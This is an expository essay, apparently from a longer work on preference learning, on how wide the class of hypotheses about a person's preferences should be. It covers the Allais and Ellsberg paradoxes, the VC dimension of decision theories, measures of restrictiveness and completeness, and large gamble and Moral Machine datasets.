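How often people show the Allais pattern depends heavily on the questions they are asked. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, gathered 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". In one experiment that John Conlisk published in 1989, 44 per cent of 236 people chose A and D with large imaginary prizes, and 7 per cent chose the opposite pair, B and C. When Conlisk presented the gambles in several steps to another group, the shares were 11 and 17 per cent. Across the 81 experiments,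 Allais's pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the prizes were imaginary, but slightly less common than its reverse when the money was real. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found the reverse pattern more often when the gamble split its risk evenly between the best and worst prizes.

Some of the evidence against expected utility may be noise. Allais's second example compares £3,000 for certain with an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, then divides both chances by four, to 25 and 20 per cent. Suppose someone follows expected utility with random errors, and the certain £3,000 has a utility advantage of 1 over the gamble. By the usual logit formula, she picks it 73 per cent of the time. Dividing the chances by four also divides the advantage by four, so she then picks the £3,000 only 56 per cent of the time. Her choices shift in the direction Allais predicted, although her preferences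 obey every axiom of expected utility.

Christina McGranaghan and colleagues made this objection in 2024. They asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can also distort valuations, so much that almost any average valuation is compatible with expected utility. They instead count someone as preferring an option only if she picks it more than half the time. In the example, noise lowered 73 per cent to 56 but couldn't lower it below 50. By this stricter test, 41 per cent of 143 earlier studies show the effect and 7 per cent show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data both figures are 10 per cent, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute largely to the choice of prizes and probabilities. So the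 effect is probably real but confined to particular kinds of gamble, and it is weaker evidence against expected utility than its fame suggests.

Theorists responded by widening the class of preferences they allowed. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, a person multiplies the value of each prize by a decision weight that need not equal its probability. Suppose she gives probabilities of 0.89, 0.11 and 0.1 the weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.14, and values 100 million francs at 1 and 500 million at 1.2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.14 × 1.2 + 0.80, or about 0.97, so she chooses A over B. C is worth 0.15 and D is worth about 0.17, so she chooses D over C.

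The second pattern concerns unknown probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People could win $100 by betting on red or on black, and most chose red. They could then bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and most chose "black or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way. No probabilities fit both choices, so a learner that assumed people's choices always follow some set of probabilities would infer that the person thinks red and black are equally likely and is indifferent between the bets in each pair.

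Most people who choose this way seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory that allows for it, called maxmin expected utility. In this theory, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the one least favorable to that bet. The urn might contain no black balls, so the worst chances are 1/3 for red and 0 for black. The worst chance for "red or yellow" is 1/3, because all 60 of the other balls might be black, and the chance for "black or yellow" is 2/3 whatever the urn holds. The theory therefore predicts both popular choices.

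In both cases, the class of allowed preferences grew only because someone designed a question whose answers no preference in the old class could predict. Ordinary purchases would have done little to expose the problem, because a flexible enough utility function can explain most of them.

### Small errors about how people choose

The designer also has to assume how a person's wants turn into choices. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in that assumption are harmless. If the system is built to assume noisily rational choices and only the assumed amount of noise is wrong, it still ranks all plans correctly. If the person's mistakes follow some other pattern, but in every situation she takes the best action more often than any other, the same system still learns which plans are best for her. If the system is built to assume perfect choices, no error in that assumption is harmless.

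Errors about patience are more dangerous. Ben, who walks to the chapel by way of the inn, gets a reward of 10 for arriving and discounts later rewards by 0.9 a day. Suppose the system assumes 0.89 and sees only that he always goes straight there. It could explain his walks by recording −178 for reaching the inn, 22 for each extra day there, 200 for going back home and 210 for going on to the chapel. These are the rewards of a man who wants the chapel, with potential shaping for the wrong discount factor added:

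| Plan | Total at 0.89 | Total at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the chapel | 8.9 | 11 |
| Stay at the inn for ever | 0 | 20 |

The system takes Ben to the chapel as long as it also plans with 0.89. If the designer then measures his patience correctly and changes 0.89 to 0.9 without learning the rewards again, the system keeps him at the inn forever.

Skalse and Abate prove that slightly wrong assumptions about a setting can do serious harm, as can slight changes to the setting. An error about people's patience or about where actions lead, however small, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that the two reward functions rank all plans alike. They also prove that a tiny disturbance in the observed behaviour can cause a large error, but the proof relies on people who care very little about anything, whom they concede are unlikely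 to exist.

These are worst cases, and a designer could avoid Ben's by limiting the size of the rewards, as with Eva's bus. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A better model of the person can therefore help a designer, but the designer can't assume that a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards.

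### Noticing that something is missing

A system can detect that its hypotheses are bad without having the right one. If Alice liked soup and picked it four times in five, she would pick it 80 times in 100, give or take 4. She picked it 60 times, which is 20 fewer, or five times that margin.

Starting in 2018, Andreea Bobu and colleagues built robots that make this kind of check. Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, but the robot can only represent preferences about the height of the cup it carries and its distance from the table's edge. An ordinary learner would adopt the weights on height and distance that best explain the push, however poorly, and would change how it carries cups everywhere. Bobu's robots first estimated how well their best hypothesis explained the push. If the person looked erratic even under that hypothesis, the robots learned little or nothing from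 the push. In later work, the robot asked the person to demonstrate the missing feature.

A poor fit can also mean that the person is careless. An assistant that can adjust its estimate of Alice's noise will conclude that she likes soup slightly and picks it 60 per cent of the time, and the poor fit will disappear. The evenings when the assistant served dinner itself are more informative, because Alice sent back both soup and salad more than half the time. Someone who liked soup wouldn't send it back that often, however careless she was, and the same is true of salad. No amount of noise can therefore make either hypothesis fit her behaviour.

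*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a person teaching a robot neglects a relevant feature that is on the robot's list. The robot infers from her demonstrations which features she controlled carefully. It discards what it had inferred about the neglected features and asks her to choose between movements that differ in them, telling her what to look at. In simulation, starting from this corrected belief beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, both the corrected belief and the explanations helped.

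The robot still needs a list of candidate features. A language model helps decide which of them are irrelevant to the task, and the robot assumes that those matter very little. When it tells the person where to look, it also assumes that she ignores everything else, so her answers can't correct a feature's wrong dismissal. If the language model decided that who chooses the dinner was irrelevant, an assistant built this way would keep Alice's wish on its list but never learn that it mattered.

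### Preference or mistake?

There are still good reasons to exclude some preferences. If Alice usually orders 12 cartons of milk and one week orders 21, she may have swapped the digits. An assistant that assumed every order was deliberate would then buy nine cartons she didn't want.

A low prior probability handles this case better than a prior of zero. Suppose the chance that she really wants 21 cartons is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that she swaps the digits when placing an order is 1 in 200. After one odd order, a slip is 50 times as likely as a real preference. After three in a row, a real preference is 800 times as likely. This works only if the slips are independent. If the shop's website lists the quantity in a confusing way, she may make the same mistake every week, and the assistant will come to treat it as a preference.

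Some hypotheses cause trouble if they are given any appreciable probability. "Wants to be worse off" can explain a customer who falls for a fraud, a patient who takes the wrong dose, and anyone harmed by the assistant's own advice, so an assistant that considers it could count its failures as successes. Established theories can have a milder form of this defect. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, show that when there are three or more possible states of the world, such as the three colours in Ellsberg's urn, there are questionnaires of any length for which maxmin expected utility fits every possible set of answers. An experimenter who used one would confirm the theory even if people answered at random. Basu and Echenique recommend restricting the theory further or controlling the questions carefully.

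Before excluding odd patterns of choice, someone has to judge which are mistakes, because a record of choices doesn't show this. Economists have argued for more than 60 years about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake, and have used several tests to try to decide.

Ruling out implausible preferences in advance discards evidence about whether people stand by their choices after thinking them over. Savage had proposed this test for his own axioms, asking readers whether they tried to behave in accordance with them. Ellsberg used it to challenge the axioms. Some of the economists and statisticians he questioned corrected their choices, but others, including Savage himself, kept theirs after seeing that they broke the axioms. Ellsberg called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly". But if Savage's axioms are binding in the way arithmetic is, it doesn't matter how many experts resist them.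 *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that anyone who breaks a principle of that kind has to correct the choice.

Another test is whether some argument shows the choice to be a blunder. The statistician Howard Raiffa offered one in 1961. In his first package of bets, you toss a coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The chance of winning is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ = ½. In the second package, you bet on black for heads and on "red or yellow" for tails. The chance is again ½ whatever the number of black balls, because each extra black ball helps the first bet as much as it hurts the second. Someone with Ellsberg's pattern prefers both halves of the first package to the matching halves of the second, although the packages are equally good. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem, and his original questions don't include a coin toss.

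Experimenters have since tried explaining this kind of hedge to people. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2023) used two versions of the urn problem, one in which the theories of ambiguity aversion permit Ellsberg's choice and one in which they forbid it. The explanation made the choice more common in the first version and less common in the second. If ambiguity aversion were only confusion, the explanation should have reduced it in both. If people had taken the explanation as a hint to avoid the unknown urn, or to accept it, their choices should also have shifted in the same direction in both versions.

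The choices people make without help still contain a lot of confusion. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports that unaided people made Ellsberg's choice just as often where the classical theories of ambiguity aversion rule it out, because another option was better in every state of the world. This suggests that those theories don't explain why most people choose as they do. In 2007 Yoram Halevy found that many people who make Ellsberg's choice also miscalculate the chances in lotteries with several stages, although a later study found a much weaker link. A learner that fitted maxmin expected utility to unaided choices would probably record some people's arithmetic errors as a dislike of unknown odds.

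An assistant could explain the hedge to Alice and see whether she changes her mind. If she still prefers the known urn, the assistant has better reason to respect her choice than if it had watched her make the same choice a hundred times. This test requires a clear account of what the mistake would be, which is possible for the urn but not for most choices. Alice's wish to choose her own dinner, for example, involves no calculation that she might have got wrong.

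## What does a wide class of possible preferences cost, and how wide should it be?

Alice's assistant could never learn that she wanted to choose her own dinner, because its designer had left that wish off the list of possible preferences. If the designer instead listed every conceivable pattern of choice and treated them all as equally likely, the list would always include the right one, but the assistant couldn't predict her next choice. Whatever Alice chose on the first 100 evenings, the patterns that fit those choices would split evenly between soup and salad for the next one. To learn anything from her choices, the assistant has to rule out some patterns in advance or treat them as less likely.

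### Theories that fit every answer

Basu and Echenique measure how much a theory allows by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the number of questions in the longest questionnaire, with two options per question, for which the theory could explain every possible set of answers. If an experiment has more questions than that, at least one possible set of answers would refute the theory, even if the questions were chosen to favour it.

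One theory is that everyone has an ideal room temperature and prefers whichever of two temperatures is closer to it. A single choice between 18 and 22 degrees can't refute this theory, because an ideal below 20 explains choosing 18 and an ideal above 20 explains choosing 22. But someone who picks 18 over 22 and also 26 over 20 would refute it, because their ideal would have to be both below 20 and above 23. Every pair of such questions rules out some combination of answers in this way, so the theory has a VC dimension of 1.

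Basu and Echenique say the same of all single-peaked preferences, which rise steadily to a best point and fall steadily after it. That is too strong, because a person may mind cold more than heat. Suppose the questions are 10 or 30 degrees, 12 or 28, and 14 or 26, and she picks 10, 28 and 14. Her ranking from worst to best could be 30, 10, 12, 28, 26, 14, 20. It rises all the way from 10 to 20 degrees and falls all the way from 20 to 30, so it is single-peaked. A similar ranking exists for any other answers, and for any number of pairs nested inside one another. The theory that everyone has some ideal temperature sounds restrictive, but it has no finite VC dimension. (Their main results don't depend on this example.)

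The class of all complete and transitive rankings also has unlimited VC dimension. If no option appears in two questions, the answers can't form a cycle, so some ranking fits them, however many questions there are. A questionnaire that repeats options can reveal a cycle, as Tversky's could, but VC dimension depends on the questionnaires that are easiest for the theory to fit.

The main results are about bets on uncertain events, such as a race between ten horses. Under expected utility, a person gives each horse a probability of winning and values a bet at its average payout. The VC dimension of this theory equals the number of horses, so any experiment with 11 questions could have refuted it.

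Choquet expected utility, which allows for Ellsberg's pattern, gives a weight to every group of horses, and the weights needn't add up. "One of horses 1 to 5 wins" and "one of horses 6 to 10 wins" may both get 0.4, even though together they cover all ten horses. The only requirement is that a group never gets less weight than a smaller group inside it. Suppose a person is asked, for each group of five, whether they would rather have £10 if one of those five wins or £5 for certain. There are 252 such groups and none contains another, so each weight can be above or below a half whatever the others are. The theory therefore fits every possible set of answers. With 20 horses and groups of ten, the same is true of 184,756 questions.

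Max-min expected utility, the pessimistic theory that fits Ellsberg's urn, has no finite limit once there are three horses. Each set of probabilities for three horses is a point in a triangle, and the range that a person considers is a region of such points. The answer to a question depends on whether the region extends past a particular line. If we draw a circle in the triangle, and any number of lines that each cut a separate thin sliver off it, a region can reach into any selection of the slivers and avoid the rest, so the theory can fit every pattern of answers to the corresponding questions.

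These figures assume that people value money at face value, that their beliefs can take any form, and that each question offers two options. Letting the utility of money vary would raise them all. Restricting beliefs would lower them. For example, max-min has a finite VC dimension if the region can have only a fixed number of corners. The number of parameters doesn't determine the VC dimension, since some theories with one parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

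### How many choices a learner needs

VC dimension also determines how much data a learner needs. A class is learnable, in the sense Basu and Echenique use, if some method will almost certainly end up predicting nearly all of a person's further answers, given enough of her choices. The method must work for every preference in the class and every source of questions. This is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of choices needed then grows in proportion to

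(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the share of wrong predictions we can tolerate and δ is the chance that the method does worse than that. Here are the results when both are 5 per cent:

| Theory | Uncertain states | VC dimension | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 10 | 260 |
| Expected utility | 20 | 20 | 460 |
| Choquet expected utility | 10 | at least 252 | at least 5,100 |
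| Choquet expected utility | 20 | at least 184,756 | at least 3.7 million |

The number of choices needed is some fixed multiple of the figure in the last column. Even if that multiple were 1, an assistant that saw one relevant choice a day would need 14 years to learn a person's Choquet preferences over ten states.

These are worst-case guarantees. A learner could still predict most people well with a very wide class if most people's preferences were simple and the learner favoured simple ones. The theorem also assumes that people never make mistakes and that their preferences belong to the class.

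### How much a theory rules out

For most theories in practical use, nobody has worked out the VC dimension. It also counts only exact fits, which can mislead. Suppose a data set is two numbers between 0 and 1, and so a point in a square. Under one theory, the second number is larger than the first. Another theory divides the square into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Each theory excludes half the possible data sets, but every point is close to a black square, so every data set nearly fits the chessboard theory.

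Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026), in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure approximate fit instead. They generate random data that satisfy some basic constraints and check how close the theory can come to them. The theory's restrictiveness is

E[*d*(theory, *f*)] / E[*d*(baseline, *f*)],

where *f* is a randomly drawn rule for the data, *d*(theory, *f*) is the distance from *f* to the closest rule the theory allows, and the baseline is some simple rule. A score of 0 means that the theory could have fitted anything. A score of 1 means that it fits random data no better than the baseline does. The chessboard theory scores about 0.02, and the theory that the second number is larger scores about 0.30.

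Restrictiveness uses only invented data. Predictive completeness, which has nothing to do with complete preferences, measures how well the theory fits real data:

(baseline's error − theory's error) / (baseline's error − smallest achievable error).

If the baseline's error is 100, the smallest achievable error is 60 and the theory's error is 62, the theory is 38/40 = 95 per cent complete.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to 25 lotteries with two prizes each. An earlier experiment had asked 179 people what guaranteed sum each lottery was worth to them. The baseline was the lottery's average payout. The constraints were that the sum must lie between the two prizes and rise if either prize or the chance of the larger one rises. Cumulative prospect theory, the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, was 95 per cent complete. A theory of disappointment aversion, in which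 people especially dislike getting less than the lottery seemed to be worth, was 27 per cent complete.

But cumulative prospect theory scored only 0.28 for restrictiveness, against 0.47 for disappointment aversion. It has three adjustable numbers, yet it would have fitted fairly well almost any answers that respected the two constraints. Its 95 per cent is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people think as the theory says.

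Of the three numbers, one sets how sharply the weight of a prize curves away from its probability. Adding it improves the fit a great deal and makes the class only slightly less restrictive. Another raises or lowers all the weights together, and adding it makes the class much less restrictive for a small gain in fit. A designer can use these comparisons to decide how to widen a class.

The scores also depend on the questions. The restrictiveness of cumulative prospect theory rose to 0.57 with three-prize lotteries and 0.83 with six-prize lotteries. A narrow class can fit well. In 466 simple games, a model with one adjustable number, in which players respond imperfectly to an opponent they expect to move at random, scored 0.97 for restrictiveness and was 73 per cent complete.

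### When nobody can write the class down

Researchers now often ask a language model to choose and fit the formula, so nobody can list the preferences the procedure could end up with. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) test the whole procedure instead. They give it invented values for 100 lotteries, let it return a prediction program, and check the program on new lotteries.

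Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the program either in a single reply or as an agent that could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds. Both methods reached about 99 per cent completeness on the real valuations. But the single reply had a restrictiveness of 0.328 and the agent only 0.025, so the agent could have fitted nearly any data.

The difference comes from the formulas the model chose. On invented data, the single replies used a standard economic formula, which multiplies the utility of each prize by a weighted probability, 92 per cent of the time, while the agent used it 10 per cent of the time. On the real valuations, both used it every time. The agent could choose from a very wide class, but it still settled on a narrow formula when people's answers supported it. The model's training may have helped, since the valuations are public.

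A wide class doesn't guarantee a good fit. Two automated systems that search machine-learning models were less restrictive than full prospect theory in this test, but their completeness was only 92 and 74 per cent. A two-parameter version of prospect theory came close to the language model's procedures in completeness. Its restrictiveness was 0.584, compared with 0.123 for the three-parameter version.

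### Ten thousand gambles

The experiments so far used few lotteries, which favours simple theories. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of lotteries, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They then built a series of progressively wider classes of theory. They let a neural network learn the best-fitting curve for the utility of money instead of choosing a formula for it, so that each class was represented by its best theory.

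Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, later fitted the same classes to the same choices. The table shows how far their predictions typically were from the share of people who chose each gamble, taking the square root of the average squared error on gambles the model hadn't seen:

| Class | What it allows | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility curve for money | 14.9 |
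| Prospect theory | Any curve for the weight of probabilities too | 14.4 |
| Value-based | Any way of scoring a gamble on its own | 13.9 |
| Unconstrained network | Any rule, so a gamble's appeal can depend on its rival | 11.6 |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility curves and two weighting curves, mixed according to the pair | 10.7 |

The largest improvement comes from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues found that the other gamble's prizes mattered most. A theory that gives each gamble a fixed value, as all utility functions do, therefore misses a systematic pattern in these choices. The gain is modest when predicting only which gamble most people chose. Expected utility predicts this correctly for 81.4 per cent of the pairs, and the unconstrained network for 84.8 per cent.

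The mixture of theories is a special case of the unconstrained network, but it does at least as well and needs less data.

With little data, the ranking is very different. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) describes a prediction contest with fewer than a hundred gambles to learn from. General-purpose learning programs given only the prizes and probabilities were typically off by 23 percentage points or more, while a psychological model called BEAST was off by 10. BEAST combines a gamble's average payout with several mental simulations, which include a tendency to avoid immediate regret.

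Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe a later contest with 210 problems to learn from and 60 to predict. Of the 20 entries, the only one that used no behavioural theory came 16th. The winner was a machine-learning program whose inputs included BEAST's predictions and the ideas behind them. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second, and the winner's lead over it could have been due to chance. Plonsky and colleagues estimate that one would have to average the choices of about 24 people to predict the next person's choice better than the winner did, and of about 15 people to do better than the entry without theory.

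Peterson and colleagues found that theories written by people outperform the learned models on datasets the size of those in earlier experiments, but the learned models overtake them as the data grow. They suggest that small experiments may have kept psychological theories simple. This matters for an assistant because it may have data on millions of people but only a few choices by Alice.

### Fifteen million moral dilemmas

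The same reversal appears in choices about lives. In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't spare everyone. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, studied about 15.2 million of these decisions, all between two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model used 22 parameters to give each kind of character a value and to add penalties for the car swerving and for pedestrians crossing illegally. A neural network with over 3,000 parameters predicted the decisions worse than the simple model when trained on small samples, but better when trained on large ones.

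They then used the network to improve the simple model. Researchers usually improve a model by looking at the cases where it disagrees most with the data, but with so many dilemmas, the biggest disagreements are often noise. In one dilemma, more than 99 per cent of 649 participants apparently let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. The simple model predicted the opposite, and so did the network, which had learned from similar dilemmas. The result was therefore probably noise, and widening the simple model to fit it would have added a preference that hardly anyone has.

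Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the simple model's predictions differed from the network's. Based on these cases, they added principles about differences between the two groups, for instance in age or sex, which closed much of the gap between the models. They also identified three effects, including a tendency to treat criminals as less than human, and confirmed them in separate experiments.

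### Simple rules and new settings

A class can also be wide in one respect and narrow in another. Seror's random rule model contains 12 fixed rules, such as "take the gamble whose worst prize is better" and "take the gamble whose most likely prize is better". The model learns only how often people follow each rule, depending on features of the pair of gambles. Its typical error was 10.8 percentage points, almost the same as that of the mixture of theories, and it did better than the mixture when there was little training data.

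To test how flexible the models were, Seror randomly shuffled the choice rates among the gambles. The rule model fitted the shuffled data no better than a constant guess. The mixture of theories removed about four-fifths of the constant guess's error, so it could fit a lot of noise.

Seror then applied the models, without retraining, to choices by 686 other people on 180 other pairs. The rule model's typical error was 12 points, against 18 for expected utility and 31 for the mixture of theories. Flexibility alone can't explain these differences, because the unconstrained network was off by only 13. Still, *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) found that two general-purpose learning methods slightly outperformed expected utility and prospect theory within most groups of people, but that economic models were more reliable when trained on one group and tested on another.

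Like the planner that merely copies a person's behaviour, the rule model can predict choices without separating wants from habits. Two rules, "take the left one" and "take the right one", account for 54 per cent of its average prediction. Seror reads these as inattention, perhaps mixed with errors that the other rules can't explain. Without these two rules, the typical error rises to 14 points. An assistant that learned "take the left one" could predict Alice's clicks, but it would be wrong to bring her whatever was on the left.

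A few rules do not explain very much either. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, assigned each choice to a rule consistent with it, using as few rules as possible for each person. The index of concentration, which runs from 0 to 1, reaches about 0.52 with the left and right rules alone. The other rules added only 0.028 on average in one data set and 0.006 in another. Three of them, based on the most striking difference in prizes, the most likely prize and the avoidance of regret, account for 82 per cent of this small gain in the first data set.

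### Between too narrow and too wide

These results suggest that how wide the class should be depends on how much data the learner has, and an assistant gets more data as it works. The more promising methods therefore include many possible preferences but make the learner start from a few of them.

If a designer makes an odd preference unlikely at first instead of impossible, it can still be discovered after a modest delay. Each of Alice's dinners multiplied the odds in favour of the truth by about 1.09 on average, so making a hypothesis a thousand times less likely at the start would delay its discovery by only about 80 dinners. The designer can include a great many odd preferences as long as their combined probability stays small.

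This approach assumes that somebody can assign sensible probabilities. Simplicity alone isn't enough to set them, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it doesn't distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make. The approach also assumes that evidence will continue to arrive, but a patient deciding whether to have an operation hasn't made 80 similar decisions for her doctors to learn from.

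Bourgin and colleagues pretrained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions for tens of thousands of invented gambles, then fine-tuned it on real choices. In the contest with fewer than a hundred gambles, this cut the squared error by 24 per cent compared with the best earlier method.

With 1 per cent of the training data from the researchers' own much larger collection, the pretrained network's squared error was 0.016, against 0.039 for the same network without pretraining. With all of the data, the two were practically equal, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. Enough real choices can therefore correct the mistakes the network learned from the theory. With fewer choices those mistakes remain, so pretraining helps only if the theory is closer to the truth than a random start is. It also requires a theory precise enough to answer thousands of invented questions. BEAST can do this for gambles,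 but no comparable theory predicts which letter Alice would send to a grieving colleague.

A learner can start with a narrow class of preferences and move to a wider one when the narrow class keeps failing. Max-min expected utility can be divided into layers by the number of corners in a person's region of probabilities. If the region is a single point, she follows expected utility. If that layer keeps failing, the learner could allow two corners, then three, and so on. Each layer has a finite VC dimension, although the whole class doesn't.

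Someone still has to choose the order of the layers, and this is a judgement about which preferences are more plausible. The learner also has to distinguish a persistent error from carelessness. Agrawal and colleagues could do this because they had millions of decisions and a network trained on them. An assistant that sees only Alice's choices has neither, though it can ask her.

A learner can estimate a person's preferences by combining her own choices with those of other people. Suppose people in general choose vegetables 30 per cent of the time, and Alice has chosen them at 9 of 10 dinners. If the learner treats the general rate as, say, 20 earlier dinners of Alice's, the estimate is (20 × 0.3 + 9)/30 = 50 per cent. Once she has chosen vegetables at 90 of 100 dinners, it becomes (20 × 0.3 + 90)/120 = 80 per cent. The more alike people are, the more dinners the general rate should count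 as.

Peterson and colleagues similarly took the mixture of theories they had trained on everyone's choices and adjusted it to each participant. Its average squared error on that person's other choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard version of prospect theory.

Borrowing assumes that Alice resembles the people in the data. A person with ordinary tastes benefits at once, but the system treats an unusual person as ordinary until she has given it enough evidence, and her first few choices may be the important ones. If nobody in the data shares her wish, the system can't learn it from them.

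An assistant could combine several of these methods by starting from what people like Alice usually want, keeping less likely possibilities open, and asking her directly when its predictions keep failing.

### From money lotteries to what people value most

Gambles suit this research because experimenters can invent thousands of them and pay people for their choices. The Moral Machine results suggest that the lesson about data applies beyond gambles, because simple models also predicted better than more flexible ones when samples were small, but worse when they were large. But the participants were deciding what imaginary cars should do, so their answers may not show what they would do if real lives were at stake.

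Some lessons don't carry over even to other choices about money. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang (2026) asked about 2,600 people to play a supplier who could promote a product to one of two customers. For example, the promotion might raise one customer's chance of buying from 10 to 11 per cent, or the other's from 5 to 10 per cent. Each option is in effect a lottery over zero, one or two sales. Half the participants saw only the customers' chances, and formulas based on these chances, rather than on the full lottery, explained their choices. The other half also saw the lottery written out, and they chose differently, though not more profitably. If writing out a risk as a lottery changes how people treat it, a model trained on lotteries may not predict decisions about health or work, where people don't see the odds written out.

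Money is also a means for most people, so the same prize can serve different basic preferences. A perfect model of Alice's choices between gambles would show how she handles risk, but not whether she wants the money for piano lessons or for her sister.

Researchers can also rule out many preferences in advance when they study money. Nearly everyone prefers a larger prize or a better chance of winning it, so the constraints that Fudenberg and colleagues imposed on their random data were uncontroversial. Such constraints are much harder to find for careers, friendships or ways of dying. Even the preference for a longer life has exceptions, because some patients refuse treatment that would extend theirs. The class of reasonable preferences is therefore wider for the things people care about most, and each person makes few choices about them.

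Average error is also a poor guide to such preferences. Suppose a system predicts whether patients will accept each of 50 treatments, and 2 patients in 100 refuse one of them, blood transfusions, for religious reasons. If the system's class of possible preferences leaves out this refusal, it makes one more mistake in every 2,500 predictions. A rival that included the refusal but did slightly worse on the other treatments could have a higher average error. For the two patients, though, a transfusion against their will might be among the worst things a doctor could do to them.
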